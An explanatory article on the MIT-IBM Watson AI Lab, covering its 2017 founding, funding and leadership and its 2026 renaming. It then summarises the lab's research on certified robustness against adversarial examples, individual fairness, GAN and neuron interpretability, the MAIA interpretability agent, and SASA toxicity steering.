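# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab: robustness, interpretability and trustworthy AI

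## How the lab was founded, funded and run

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a joint research laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two founded it in September 2017, when IBM pledged $240 million over ten years. In April 2026 they turned it into the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which works on quantum computing and algorithms as well as artificial intelligence. Before then, the lab's researchers worked on subjects including computer chips, drug molecules, weather forecasts and racial bias in US housing. Some of their work examined whether an AI system will behave as people expect and, when it does not, whether anyone can find out why.

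Most of the systems in that work are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose numerical settings a computer adjusts using examples. A language model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, is a neural network trained to predict text. Robustness is how well a model's answers hold up when its inputs change. Interpretability research explains what the internal parts of a model compute. Fairness means that a model does not treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex. IBM and the lab use "trustworthy AI" for work on making AI systems robust, fair, explainable and reliable.

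### The 2017 agreement

MIT and IBM announced the lab on September 7, 2017. Anantha Chandrakasan, MIT's new dean of engineering, who negotiated for the university, told Axios that talks had begun only that summer. The announcement, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences republished, described the money as an investment that would support research by both IBM's and MIT's scientists, so Axios was not quite right to call it a donation to MIT. The partners expected more than 100 scientists, professors and students to take part, some at IBM's research lab in Kendall Square and some on the neighboring MIT campus.

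Before IBM, no single company had underwritten an entire laboratory at MIT, according to Darrow (2017), in *IBM Ponies Up $240 Million For Watson Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT*. MIT had already taken company money for AI research, such as Toyota's sponsorship of work on autonomous vehicles inside the university's computer science laboratory. Chandrakasan told Darrow that researchers would not have to use IBM technology and could choose whatever suited their work.

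The partners set four research areas: AI algorithms; the "physics of AI", meaning new hardware and the overlap with quantum computing; applications in industries such as health care and cybersecurity; and "shared prosperity", meaning the economic effects of AI and ways to spread its benefits. The lab's overall aims included ethics as well as economics. In an MIT News *3Q* interview, Chandrakasan said researchers would look for ways to reduce bias in data and to ensure that AI systems behave ethically once in use. Neither robustness nor interpretability had its own area, but the lab worked on both. By 2019, MIT reported, researchers from the two institutions were building tools to find and repair faults inside neural networks.

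MIT and IBM plausibly own the lab's intellectual property jointly, but the evidence for this comes from press reports. The trade site CIOL reported that they would share ownership and that IBM would have an option to use the intellectual property in commercial products. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Names, Big Funding* repeated this account from the technology site VentureBeat, but called the matter "not completely clear". The partners did not mention ownership in their announcement, although they promised publications, open-source releases and startups, and Chandrakasan spoke of licensing technology. Under MIT's standing policy, *13.1 Intellectual Property*, the university owns what comes out of its collaborations and sponsored research agreements, but the policy does not show what the contract with IBM provides.

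### The money

IBM's pledge averages $24 million a year. MIT reported that the lab spent $9.4 million in the 2020–21 academic year, including $8.1 million in research money that MIT's departments, laboratories and centers administered. The total spent was about 39 percent of the pledge's yearly average.

MIT did not explain the gap. The pledge also covered IBM's own scientists, and MIT did not say whether the $9.4 million includes any of their costs or any money from other companies. It also did not say whether IBM had ever meant to spend the same amount each year. Two later annual reports, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2023) and MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2025), repeat the $240 million and give no yearly spending. These figures do not show how much of the pledge IBM has paid, or how much of it reached MIT.

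IBM also gave MIT $800,000 in cloud-computing credits and a supercomputer worth nearly $12 million. In its report for 2018–19, MIT listed both under a separate campus program, the MIT Quest for Intelligence, rather than under the lab.

Other companies could pay to join the lab as corporate members and co-fund projects in it. The first were Samsung, the medical device company Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. David Cox, IBM's director of the lab, said at the time that such deals might double the lab's $240 million in funding (Xconomy, *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*). By mid-2021 the lab had signed seven members and raised $30 million from them, an eighth of what it needed to double IBM's pledge. The seven were Nexplore, Samsung, Boston Scientific, the bank Wells Fargo, the London Stock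 Exchange Group, the energy company Woodside and the chemicals company Evonik.

In return, a member got between one and five active research projects, software that IBM's engineers adapted to its business, and introductions to MIT's faculty and students. For one member, researchers built a model that forecasts demand and plans inventory in a single step. The lab predicted that the model would save more than $20 million a year at full scale because the company could hold less safety stock. Another team worked on ultrasound images of blood vessels to help doctors choose the right size of stent. Cox and his MIT counterpart, Aude Oliva, wrote in the lab's 2023–24 report that "a significant portion" of the research portfolio had fed into IBM's watsonx software and Granite, IBM's family of openly released language models.

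### From proposal to award

Researchers competed for the lab's money through calls for proposals. According to MIT's 2020–21 report, experts from both the MIT and IBM teams reviewed each proposal before a steering committee discussed it in an advisory role. The proposals were then ranked, and the lab's chairs made the final decision.

The steering committee, new that year, had two members from MIT, Antonio Torralba and Daniel Huttenlocher, and two from IBM, Lisa Amini and Jeffrey Welser. The committee only advised, and MIT did not say what happened when the chairs disagreed.

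In its first two years the lab received 253 proposals and made 83 grants, about one in three, which is a good rate by the standards of research funding. By mid-2021 the totals had reached more than 330 proposals and 125 grants, which implies that the lab funded roughly half of the proposals from the second two years.

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's early grants ranged from one year of seed money to several years of funding. As late as 2020–21, the lab started two large "signature" projects that MIT called long-term bets. One aimed to build linguistic structure into neural networks, and the other to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. By August 2025, the lab's proposal template capped awards at one year and asked for two to five pages with planned milestones and deliverables. The template's sample budget covered two semesters of support for one graduate student, two weeks of a professor's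 summer pay and a trip to a conference. Teams could report their progress and apply for a renewal, so projects could still continue one year at a time.

The successor lab has kept the cap. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* requires every project to have a lead investigator from each institution and allows no team members from outside the two. A researcher without a partner at the other institution can ask Kenney Ng, the lab's science program manager, to help find one. The new template (MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, 2026) again requires a list of milestones and deliverables. The first call opened on May 4, 2026 and closed on June 15, with decisions due on August 17 and work due to start on September 1. Funded teams must write a three-to-five-page final report and help review other people's proposals.

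Project budgets now range from $150,000 to $300,000. In 2020–21, MIT counted about 100 active projects and research spending was $8.1 million, or about $81,000 per project. The budget and spending figures may not cover the same costs, but the newer awards look considerably larger.

### Who ran it

Each institution supplied a chair and a director. Chandrakasan was the founding chair for MIT, and his IBM counterpart was Dario Gil, then the IBM Research vice president responsible for AI and IBM Q, the company's quantum computing program. MIT appointed Torralba, a computer vision researcher, as its director on September 20, 2017, less than two weeks after the announcement, according to MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. In February 2018, IBM chose Cox, who had spent 11 years at Harvard working across neuroscience and machine intelligence, according to Xconomy's *Chasing A.I.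 Breakthroughs*.

In June 2018, MIT's provost announced that Torralba would also become the first director of the Quest for Intelligence. Schmidt (2018), in *Antonio Torralba appointed director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*, presents his record at the lab as a reason for the choice. By then Oliva, a research scientist in the same computer science laboratory, was executive director on the MIT side, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Torralba was still leading the lab with Cox in MIT's report for 2018–19. By the 2020–21 report, Oliva had taken his place, and Torralba had joined the steering committee and become head of MIT's faculty in AI and decision-making. MIT gave no reason for the change in that report.

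In spring 2019 the lab joined the Schwarzman College of Computing as one of the college's six independent research units. The lab's report for 2021–22, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2022), lists Huttenlocher, the college's dean, as a second chair for MIT, giving MIT two chairs to IBM's one.

Gil became IBM's director of research, and the lab still listed him as its IBM chair in its January 2025 report. By April 2026 Jay Gambetta held both posts. The IBM chair seems to go with the job of running IBM Research, though neither partner explained the change when they announced the successor lab. Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, has remained the MIT chair throughout, and Cox and Oliva are still the directors.

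### Final totals and the change of 2026

The lab's successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, counted more than 210 funded projects, more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures from 2017 to 2026 in its closing summary, *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. It also counted 54 innovations that industry members had put to use. More than 150 MIT faculty members and more than 200 IBM researchers took part, and the Watson AI Lab funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers.

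In mid-2021 MIT counted 130 peer-reviewed papers that MIT and IBM researchers had written together. The later figure of 1,500 covers articles that the projects "led to", which looks like a looser test, so output probably did not grow more than tenfold in five years. If grants and projects are the same unit, the lab came to start fewer projects, with 125 in its first four years and only about 85 in the nearly five that followed. Active projects fell from about 100 in 2020–21 to 55 in 2023–24.

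MIT and IBM announced the lab's new name on April 29, 2026, in *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*. They reasoned that AI had entered everyday use and that quantum computing was getting close to it. They divided the lab into three areas, each with one lead from MIT and one from IBM. Jacob Andreas and Kenney Ng lead AI, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Vasileios Kalantzis lead algorithms, and Aram Harrow and Hanhee Paik lead quantum computing. Chandrakasan looked forward to "another decade of impact", but the partners did not give a funding figure for it.

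Trustworthy AI is still part of the first of these areas, where the plans include small, efficient language models and AI systems for businesses, meant for settings where "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential". None of the three areas corresponds to the 2017 area on shared prosperity, although Neil Thompson, an MIT economist who studies the future of work, is still on the staff list in MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are*. That list has one name under AI safety, one under explainability and eleven under quantum computing. The labels are rough, since Navid Azizan, who has worked in the lab on when to trust a model's output, is listed under machine learning.

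## Robustness and fairness: guarantees about small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have made such attacks work on physical objects as well as on image files, which matters for systems such as driverless cars.

Researchers usually measured robustness by attacking a network and recording how large a change the attack needed to fool it, so the result depended on the attack. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.6, the smallest change that fools the network is at most 0.6, but a better attack might need only 0.3. Similarly, adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, teaches a network to resist the attacks that produced those examples, but other attacks may still fool it. By 2017,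 one attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

A robustness guarantee is a proof that changing an input by less than a certain distance, called the certified radius, cannot alter the model's decision, whatever attack is used. Researchers often measure this distance as the largest change to any single pixel, or as the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers.

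A group around Luca Daniel of MIT and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research worked on such guarantees from the lab's first months. The group's papers on two methods, CLEVER and CROWN, both list the lab as one of several funders of Daniel and his MIT colleague Tsui-Wei Weng.

### CLEVER: estimating a safe distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a robustness score that does not depend on any attack. CLEVER, as they named it, rests on a division. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Suppose that the top class leads another by 3 points, and that this lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of distance. The image then has to move at least 0.3 before the other class can overtake. In symbols, the safe distance is

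min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j

where x₀ is the image, c is the predicted class, f gives the scores, and L_j is the steepest rate at which the lead over class j can change near x₀.

If L_j is exact, this is a proven bound. But an image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody can search every point around it for the steepest slope. Weng and colleagues instead computed the slope at random points near the image and kept the largest from each batch of 1,024 points. After 500 batches, they fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to the 500 slopes they had kept. They took the curve's finite upper end as their estimate of L_j.

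On ResNet-50, a common image network, the average CLEVER score was 0.299 when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.647, so the score was a cautious estimate on average. On another network, Inception-v3, attacks succeeded within the distance the score marked as safe for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues replied that the score was too high by only a small amount, and on the other two ImageNet networks this happened for at most 4 percent of images.

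Three months later, Ian Goodfellow raised a more basic objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). A rounding step in front of a network can snap each pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the pictures and leaves the network as easy to fool as before. But the graph of the rounding step is a staircase, so its slope is zero at almost any random point. CLEVER divides by that slope, so the score comes out as high as the method allows.

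CLEVER applies only to functions without sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp. The ramps are so narrow that random sampling almost never lands on one. He also pointed out that ordinary computer rounding can flatten slopes unintentionally, and that CLEVER doesn't warn the user when this happens. He stressed that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not an actual bound.

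That October, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) addressed masked gradients, slopes hidden by a step like the staircase, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They kept the step when running the network but used a smooth substitute when computing slopes, and tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The fix works if the user knows which step to replace, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It does not help with numerical failures that the user has not noticed.

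### CROWN: proving a bound

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the CLEVER score "is not a certified lower bound", so it does not give a guarantee. All five had worked on CLEVER. Their new method, CROWN, does give a certified bound.

Finding the exact size of the smallest harmful change was impractical for networks of useful size. The problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Reluplex, which gives exact answers, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN trades exactness for speed, but it still proves that no change below a certain size is harmful.

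A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A toy network with one input and one ReLU computes f(x) = x + 1.2 − ReLU(x), where a positive result means "yes". At x = 0 the result is 1.2. Can the result turn negative anywhere between x = −1 and x = 1?

The crude approach bounds each term separately. The smallest x is −1 and the largest ReLU(x) is 1, so f is at least −1 + 1.2 − 1 = −0.8. This bound doesn't show that f stays positive, because it combines the worst case for x with the worst case for the ReLU, which occur at different inputs. CROWN accounts for the fact that both terms depend on the same x by bounding the ReLU with a line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above 0.5x + 0.5. Substituting that line for the ReLU gives f(x) ≥ x + 1.2 − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.7, which is at least 0.2 over the whole range, so the sign of f cannot flip.

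In a full network, CROWN encloses every unit between two lines in this way. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u/(u − l) × (x − l), which gives 0.5x + 0.5 in the toy case. The lower line is either zero or x, whichever is closer to the ReLU overall. The method then works backward from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight on it. This produces a single linear function of the input, and a short formula gives that function's lowest value within any chosen distance of the original input.

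To find the certified radius, the program tries a distance, raises it if the proof succeeds and lowers it if the proof fails. In the toy network, the crude method certifies distances up to 0.6 from x = 0, while the lines certify distances up to 1.2, which is the true limit because f(−1.2) = 0. In larger networks, the gaps between lines and units add up from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists.

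Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method by several of the same people, on 100 test images per network. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, CROWN certified an average change of 0.00169 per pixel, 26 percent more than Fast-Lin's 0.00134. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image, compared with 9 for Fast-Lin. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the improvement was 21 percent. CROWN could also handle units other than ReLUs, unlike Fast-Lin.

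The radii were tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00169 is less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

### What tools can certify now

Huan Zhang, a co-author of both CLEVER and CROWN, now leads work on CROWN's descendant, α,β-CROWN, with a student at the University of Illinois. The α stands for the lines' adjustable slopes, which the program tunes to make the final bound as tight as it can. The β part handles units that the lines enclose badly. It splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is positive, and proves each separately. The ReLU is exactly a straight line in each case, so that unit no longer loosens the bound.

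The tool had the highest score in the 2021 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, which is held yearly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it won again this year, placing first in both tracks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample, and the organizers penalized one of its answers. Neither MIT nor IBM is among the team's institutions, so the lab can claim credit only for the earlier work from which the tool developed.

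The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck, too, tunes the slopes of its lines the way α-CROWN does.

Progress since 2018 is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, and a network that size could take Reluplex hours to check. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within the 116-second limit. Engineers can now run the same kind of check from commercial software, as described in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

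α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for the largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the tool solved only 61.5 percent of the problems. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply and rescale values in ways that are hard to enclose between lines. The organizers credited another tool, ACT, with proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for some caution because the problem set leaves out most cases with known counterexamples and so would rarely expose a false proof.

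A better measure of the field is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for seven-layer networks that researchers trained specially to be certifiable:

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
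| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for a larger radius greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from two brightness steps to eight lowers accuracy from 83.5 percent to 57.2 percent.

### Randomized smoothing and its cost to some classes

Randomized smoothing works without examining the inside of the network. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all and takes the majority answer. A small change to the original input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

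If the noise has standard deviation σ and more than half of the copies, a share p, get the winning label, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius, can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and 90 percent agreement, the certified radius is about 0.32. Because the user estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

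For the same level of agreement, more noise gives a larger radius, but Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues showed in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that it also harms some classes more than others. If the set of inputs that a network labels "cat" is compact and surrounded by other classes, many noisy copies of a cat picture land outside it. As the noise grows, the smoothed classifier's cat region shrinks. In one of their toy examples, one class's region shrank so far that the classifier got every member of that class wrong.

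The effect is strong for images because they have many dimensions. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.12 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture moves it about 6.7 units in straight-line distance. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) restates the theorem for a class that occupies only one region, roughly a ball of radius R. With K classes and N dimensions, that region has vanished by the time the noise level σ reaches R√K/√N. For example, with ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, a region of radius 5 has vanished at a noise level of about 0.29.

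The same paper reports accuracy for each class. With σ = 0.12, a smoothed classifier correctly identified 67 percent of cats and 92 percent of its best class. In another test, the figures were 22 percent for cats and 68 percent for ships. Some classes are harder to identify even without noise, so smoothing does not explain all of these gaps, and the theorem is stronger evidence. The finding becomes a matter of fairness in the ordinary sense when the classes concern people, for example when they are diagnoses and patients with one disease are diagnosed less accurately so that the average patient can have a guarantee.

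### Individual fairness as robustness

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, for example two applicants who differ only in name. This looks a lot like robustness, because a change of name is a change to the input that should not affect the decision.

Mikhail Yurochkin, Amanda Bower and Yuekai Sun built a training method on this likeness in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). Ordinary training picks the settings θ that give the lowest average loss, or error, on the training data. Their method, SenSR, picks the settings that give the lowest loss on the worst data set within reach:

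min over θ of max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(Z, θ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on an example Z, E_P is the average over a data set P, and U contains every data set close enough to the real one. Fairness enters through the definition of closeness. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun measure how far one data set must be moved to match another. Moves along sensitive directions, such as the one that separates typical names of different groups, count as short, and moves in other directions count as long. The worst data set in U is therefore much like the real one with the names changed in whatever way raises the loss most.

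In an invented example, a model scores applicants as 2 × skill + 0.5 × name, where the name coordinate is −1 for one group and +1 for another. An applicant with skill 1 and name −1 gets 1.5. If 1.5 is the correct score, ordinary training has no error to correct. SenSR also evaluates the same applicant with name +1, which gives a score of 2.5 and a squared error of 1. A model that ignores the name and gives 1.5 points per unit of skill has no error in either case, so its loss under SenSR is lower.

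Adversarial training has the same structure, with an inner search for the worst change and an outer search for better settings. It also has the same limit, since doing well against the changes found in training does not prove that a new applicant will get the same result under every name.

The harder objection is that someone has to choose which differences count as irrelevant. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun write that their distance can encode "the correct notion of individual fairness" for a task, which assumes that somebody knows what that notion is. Names are an easy case, but a gap in employment may reflect parental leave or a lack of reliability, and a postcode may stand in for race or for the length of the commute. The model can pick up the same bias from any sensitive direction left off the list, while too long a list removes information that an employer may fairly use. *SenSeI* (2020),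 a paper on a related method, cites an attempt to learn the distance from people's judgments instead, which may well give better distances but leaves the choice to whoever picks the judges.

### Changes that the guarantees leave out

A certified radius shows that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. For example, a network can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign with a large certified radius. The proof also depends on software and arithmetic, and the rounding problem Goodfellow raised has not been fully solved. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact numbers while real networks use rounded ones, so answers very close to a decision boundary can depend on numerical details.

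The larger limitation is that these guarantees cover only small changes to each pixel. Rain, a new camera angle or a sticker can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255, yet a person can still easily tell what the picture shows. Some researchers have started to certify networks against changes of this sort. One problem set in the 2026 competition covers camera movement in indoor scenes. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. Another set covers handwritten digits slanted by a second neural network. The tool solved all 72 problems, but the guarantee covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

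Text is harder still, because no measure of distance between sentences matches a difference in meaning. For one set of problems, researchers reworded sentences, turned each version into 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, classifies every point in the box correctly. In 662 of 1,080 cases it found a point that the network misclassifies, although such a point need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. For chatbots, researchers have returned to attacking the model to find failures, now with automated adversarial testing.

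## Interpretability: finding and changing what happens inside a model

A robustness proof can show that a network's decision will not change, but researchers have to look inside the network to explain how it reached that decision. One of the lab's early interpretability projects did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image through a series of layers.

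*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a generator that draws trees has particular units for trees. Three of the seven researchers, including Antonio Torralba, listed the lab as an affiliation, and the lab helped fund the work.

### Matching units to objects

The layer that Bau and colleagues studied most has 512 units. Each unit is an image filter, and its output is a small grid of numbers showing where in the picture the filter is active. They enlarged this grid to the size of the finished picture and marked every pixel where the number passed a threshold. A separate network that outlines objects marked every pixel showing, for example, a tree. They then compared the two regions:

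IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose trees cover 30 pixels of a 100-pixel picture, the unit is active on 20 pixels, and 15 pixels belong to both regions. Together the regions cover 35 pixels, so the score is 15/35, or about 0.43. A unit active everywhere would cover all 30 tree pixels but score only 0.30, because the union would also include the 70 pixels without trees.

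In a generator that produces pictures of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures, even though the tables differed in color, material and viewing angle. In a 14-layer generator that produces pictures of living rooms, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects, and units from layer 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colors.

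### Switching units off and on

A unit can have a high overlap score for trees without helping to draw them. One group of units might draw the trees while another encodes their location so that later layers can add shadows. Both groups would score highly because they are active where trees appear, but switching off the second would not remove the trees.

Bau and colleagues therefore forced the chosen units to zero, kept the random input and all the other units the same, and ran the remaining layers again. They also ran those layers with the chosen units forced to the average level they reach where the object is present. Only the chosen units differ between the two runs, so they must have caused any difference between the pictures. For trees, the average causal effect is the share of tree pixels with the units on minus the share with them off. If trees fill 40 percent of the pixels with the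 units on and 5 percent with them off, the effect is 35 percentage points. Bau and colleagues also divided the effect by how common the object normally is, to compare rare objects with common ones.

An object usually depends on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try them all. The researchers used a program that switched each unit partly on or off and gradually adjusted these settings to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept the set small.

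In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. The same method only shrank tables and chairs. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that a generator can hardly avoid producing objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room.

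Switching on "door" units added a door of matching size and style to a building, but did not add one to the sky or a tree. The later layers suppressed the change there, and Bau and colleagues could not explain how.

The most practical experiment removed visual flaws. By looking at the pictures in which each unit was most active, a person could find 20 units linked to obvious flaws in about ten minutes. Switching them off reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the random units. The researchers measured the distance on 10,000 pictures chosen because the faulty units were highly active in them, so the gain for ordinary pictures was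 probably smaller.

### Units without a name and units with several meanings

The matching step finds only concepts that someone has labeled. The outlining network could recognize 336 kinds of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials. One unit in the living-room generator responded reliably to the white bands above and below a letterboxed picture, but the method had no label for them.

To measure this gap, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in one layer. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The method confidently labeled 154 of these and missed the other 47. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. A longer list of labels might recover many of the 47, but people did not agree on a word for the remaining 311 units.

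Some units may serve several concepts. People who saw the 20 pictures that most activated one unit called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 pictures it responded mostly to ceilings. Switching off a unit like this to remove sofas could also damage ceilings. Searching for sets of units helps when a concept is spread over several units, but it doesn't solve this problem.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, makes the more general objection that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components". If so, single neurons and filters are often the wrong pieces to study. One alternative is sparse dictionary learning, which describes a layer's activity as a mixture of learned patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Each pattern can involve many units, which it can share with many other patterns. The review also warns that current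 ways of breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

### MAIA: an agent that runs the experiments

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, replaces the fixed list of labels with open-ended descriptions that it tests by experiment. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the lab among its funders, along with Open Philanthropy, Hyundai and Intel. Torralba was again one of the researchers, as was Jacob Andreas, who now co-leads AI research at the successor lab.

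MAIA, the agent, consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that handles text and images, and a set of software tools. To explain a unit, it often starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. It then proposes explanations and tests them by writing short programs that create or edit pictures. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the photographs showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. The unit might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's activity rose.

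Rott Shaham and colleagues judged each description of a unit by how well it predicted the unit's response to new pictures. They tested 100 units from each of three vision networks. MAIA's descriptions predicted better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that describes a fixed set of pictures without running experiments. MAIA's descriptions were often about as good as those of human experts, who described a quarter of the units.

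The researchers also built 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others responded to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 percent of comparisons, and to an expert's in 53 percent. But they preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 percent, a wider margin than MAIA's, so the results are better evidence that MAIA matches experts than that it beats them.

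In another experiment, MAIA helped repair a classifier. The network had learned to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. When the researchers changed the pairings, its accuracy was 73.1 percent. They gave MAIA 50 informative units, and it selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dog rather than the background. A simple classifier using only those 22 reached 83.7 percent. A standard statistical method for selecting units reached 75.7 percent with 22 units when it used the same skewed data, and 86.5 percent when it used balanced data, which MAIA did not have.

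The conference version of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* reports that GPT-4V was only 69.0 percent accurate when it chose units from a fixed set of pictures, without running experiments, so MAIA's advantage probably came from its experiments and not just from a strong underlying model.

MAIA sometimes accepted its first hypothesis on weak evidence or drew conclusions from too few images. To reduce this bias, the researchers let it use a new instance of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the results. Its image tools also sometimes failed, for example when prompted for a flagpole without a flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that MAIA still needed human supervision and might miss faults.

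Researchers have since used the same tools with other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent called SAIA that can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has more freedom in writing its experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent labels visual concepts found in a network by a sparse autoencoder, a form of sparse dictionary learning. This partly answers the objection about single units, because the agent can test a pattern spread over many units just as it tests one neuron.

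### SASA: steering a language model away from toxic text

Irene Ko worked on trustworthy AI during her PhD at MIT with Luca Daniel and Pin-Yu Chen, whose group had developed CLEVER and CROWN. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), a method that uses a language model's own internal representation to make its output less toxic. The lab partly funded the work.

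A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, from which it computes a probability for every possible next token. Ko and colleagues ran about two million online comments through a model, each of which people had rated for toxicity. They recorded the list of numbers at the end of each comment, then computed the average for non-toxic comments, μ₁, and for toxic ones, μ₂. The boundary lies halfway between the two. For a text with representation g, the distance to the boundary, or margin, is

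m = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖, with b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 and w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2

Σ describes how the numbers vary together within each group. A positive margin means the text is on the non-toxic side of the boundary. If the representation were a single number that averaged 3 for non-toxic text and 1 for toxic text, the boundary would be at 2, and a text at 2.5 would have a margin of 0.5.

While the model is writing, SASA computes this margin for the text so far plus each likely next token. It then adjusts the probabilities:

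p = softmax(s + β × π)

Here s stands for the model's original scores for the tokens, π for the margins rescaled to add up to 1, and β for the strength of the adjustment. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely at first and have rescaled margins of 0.6 and 0.4, setting β to 10 changes their probabilities to about 88 and 12 percent. The final version of the paper, *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives a real example in which SASA reduced the probability of "die" from 3 percent to 0.3 percent when the model was continuing an abusive message.

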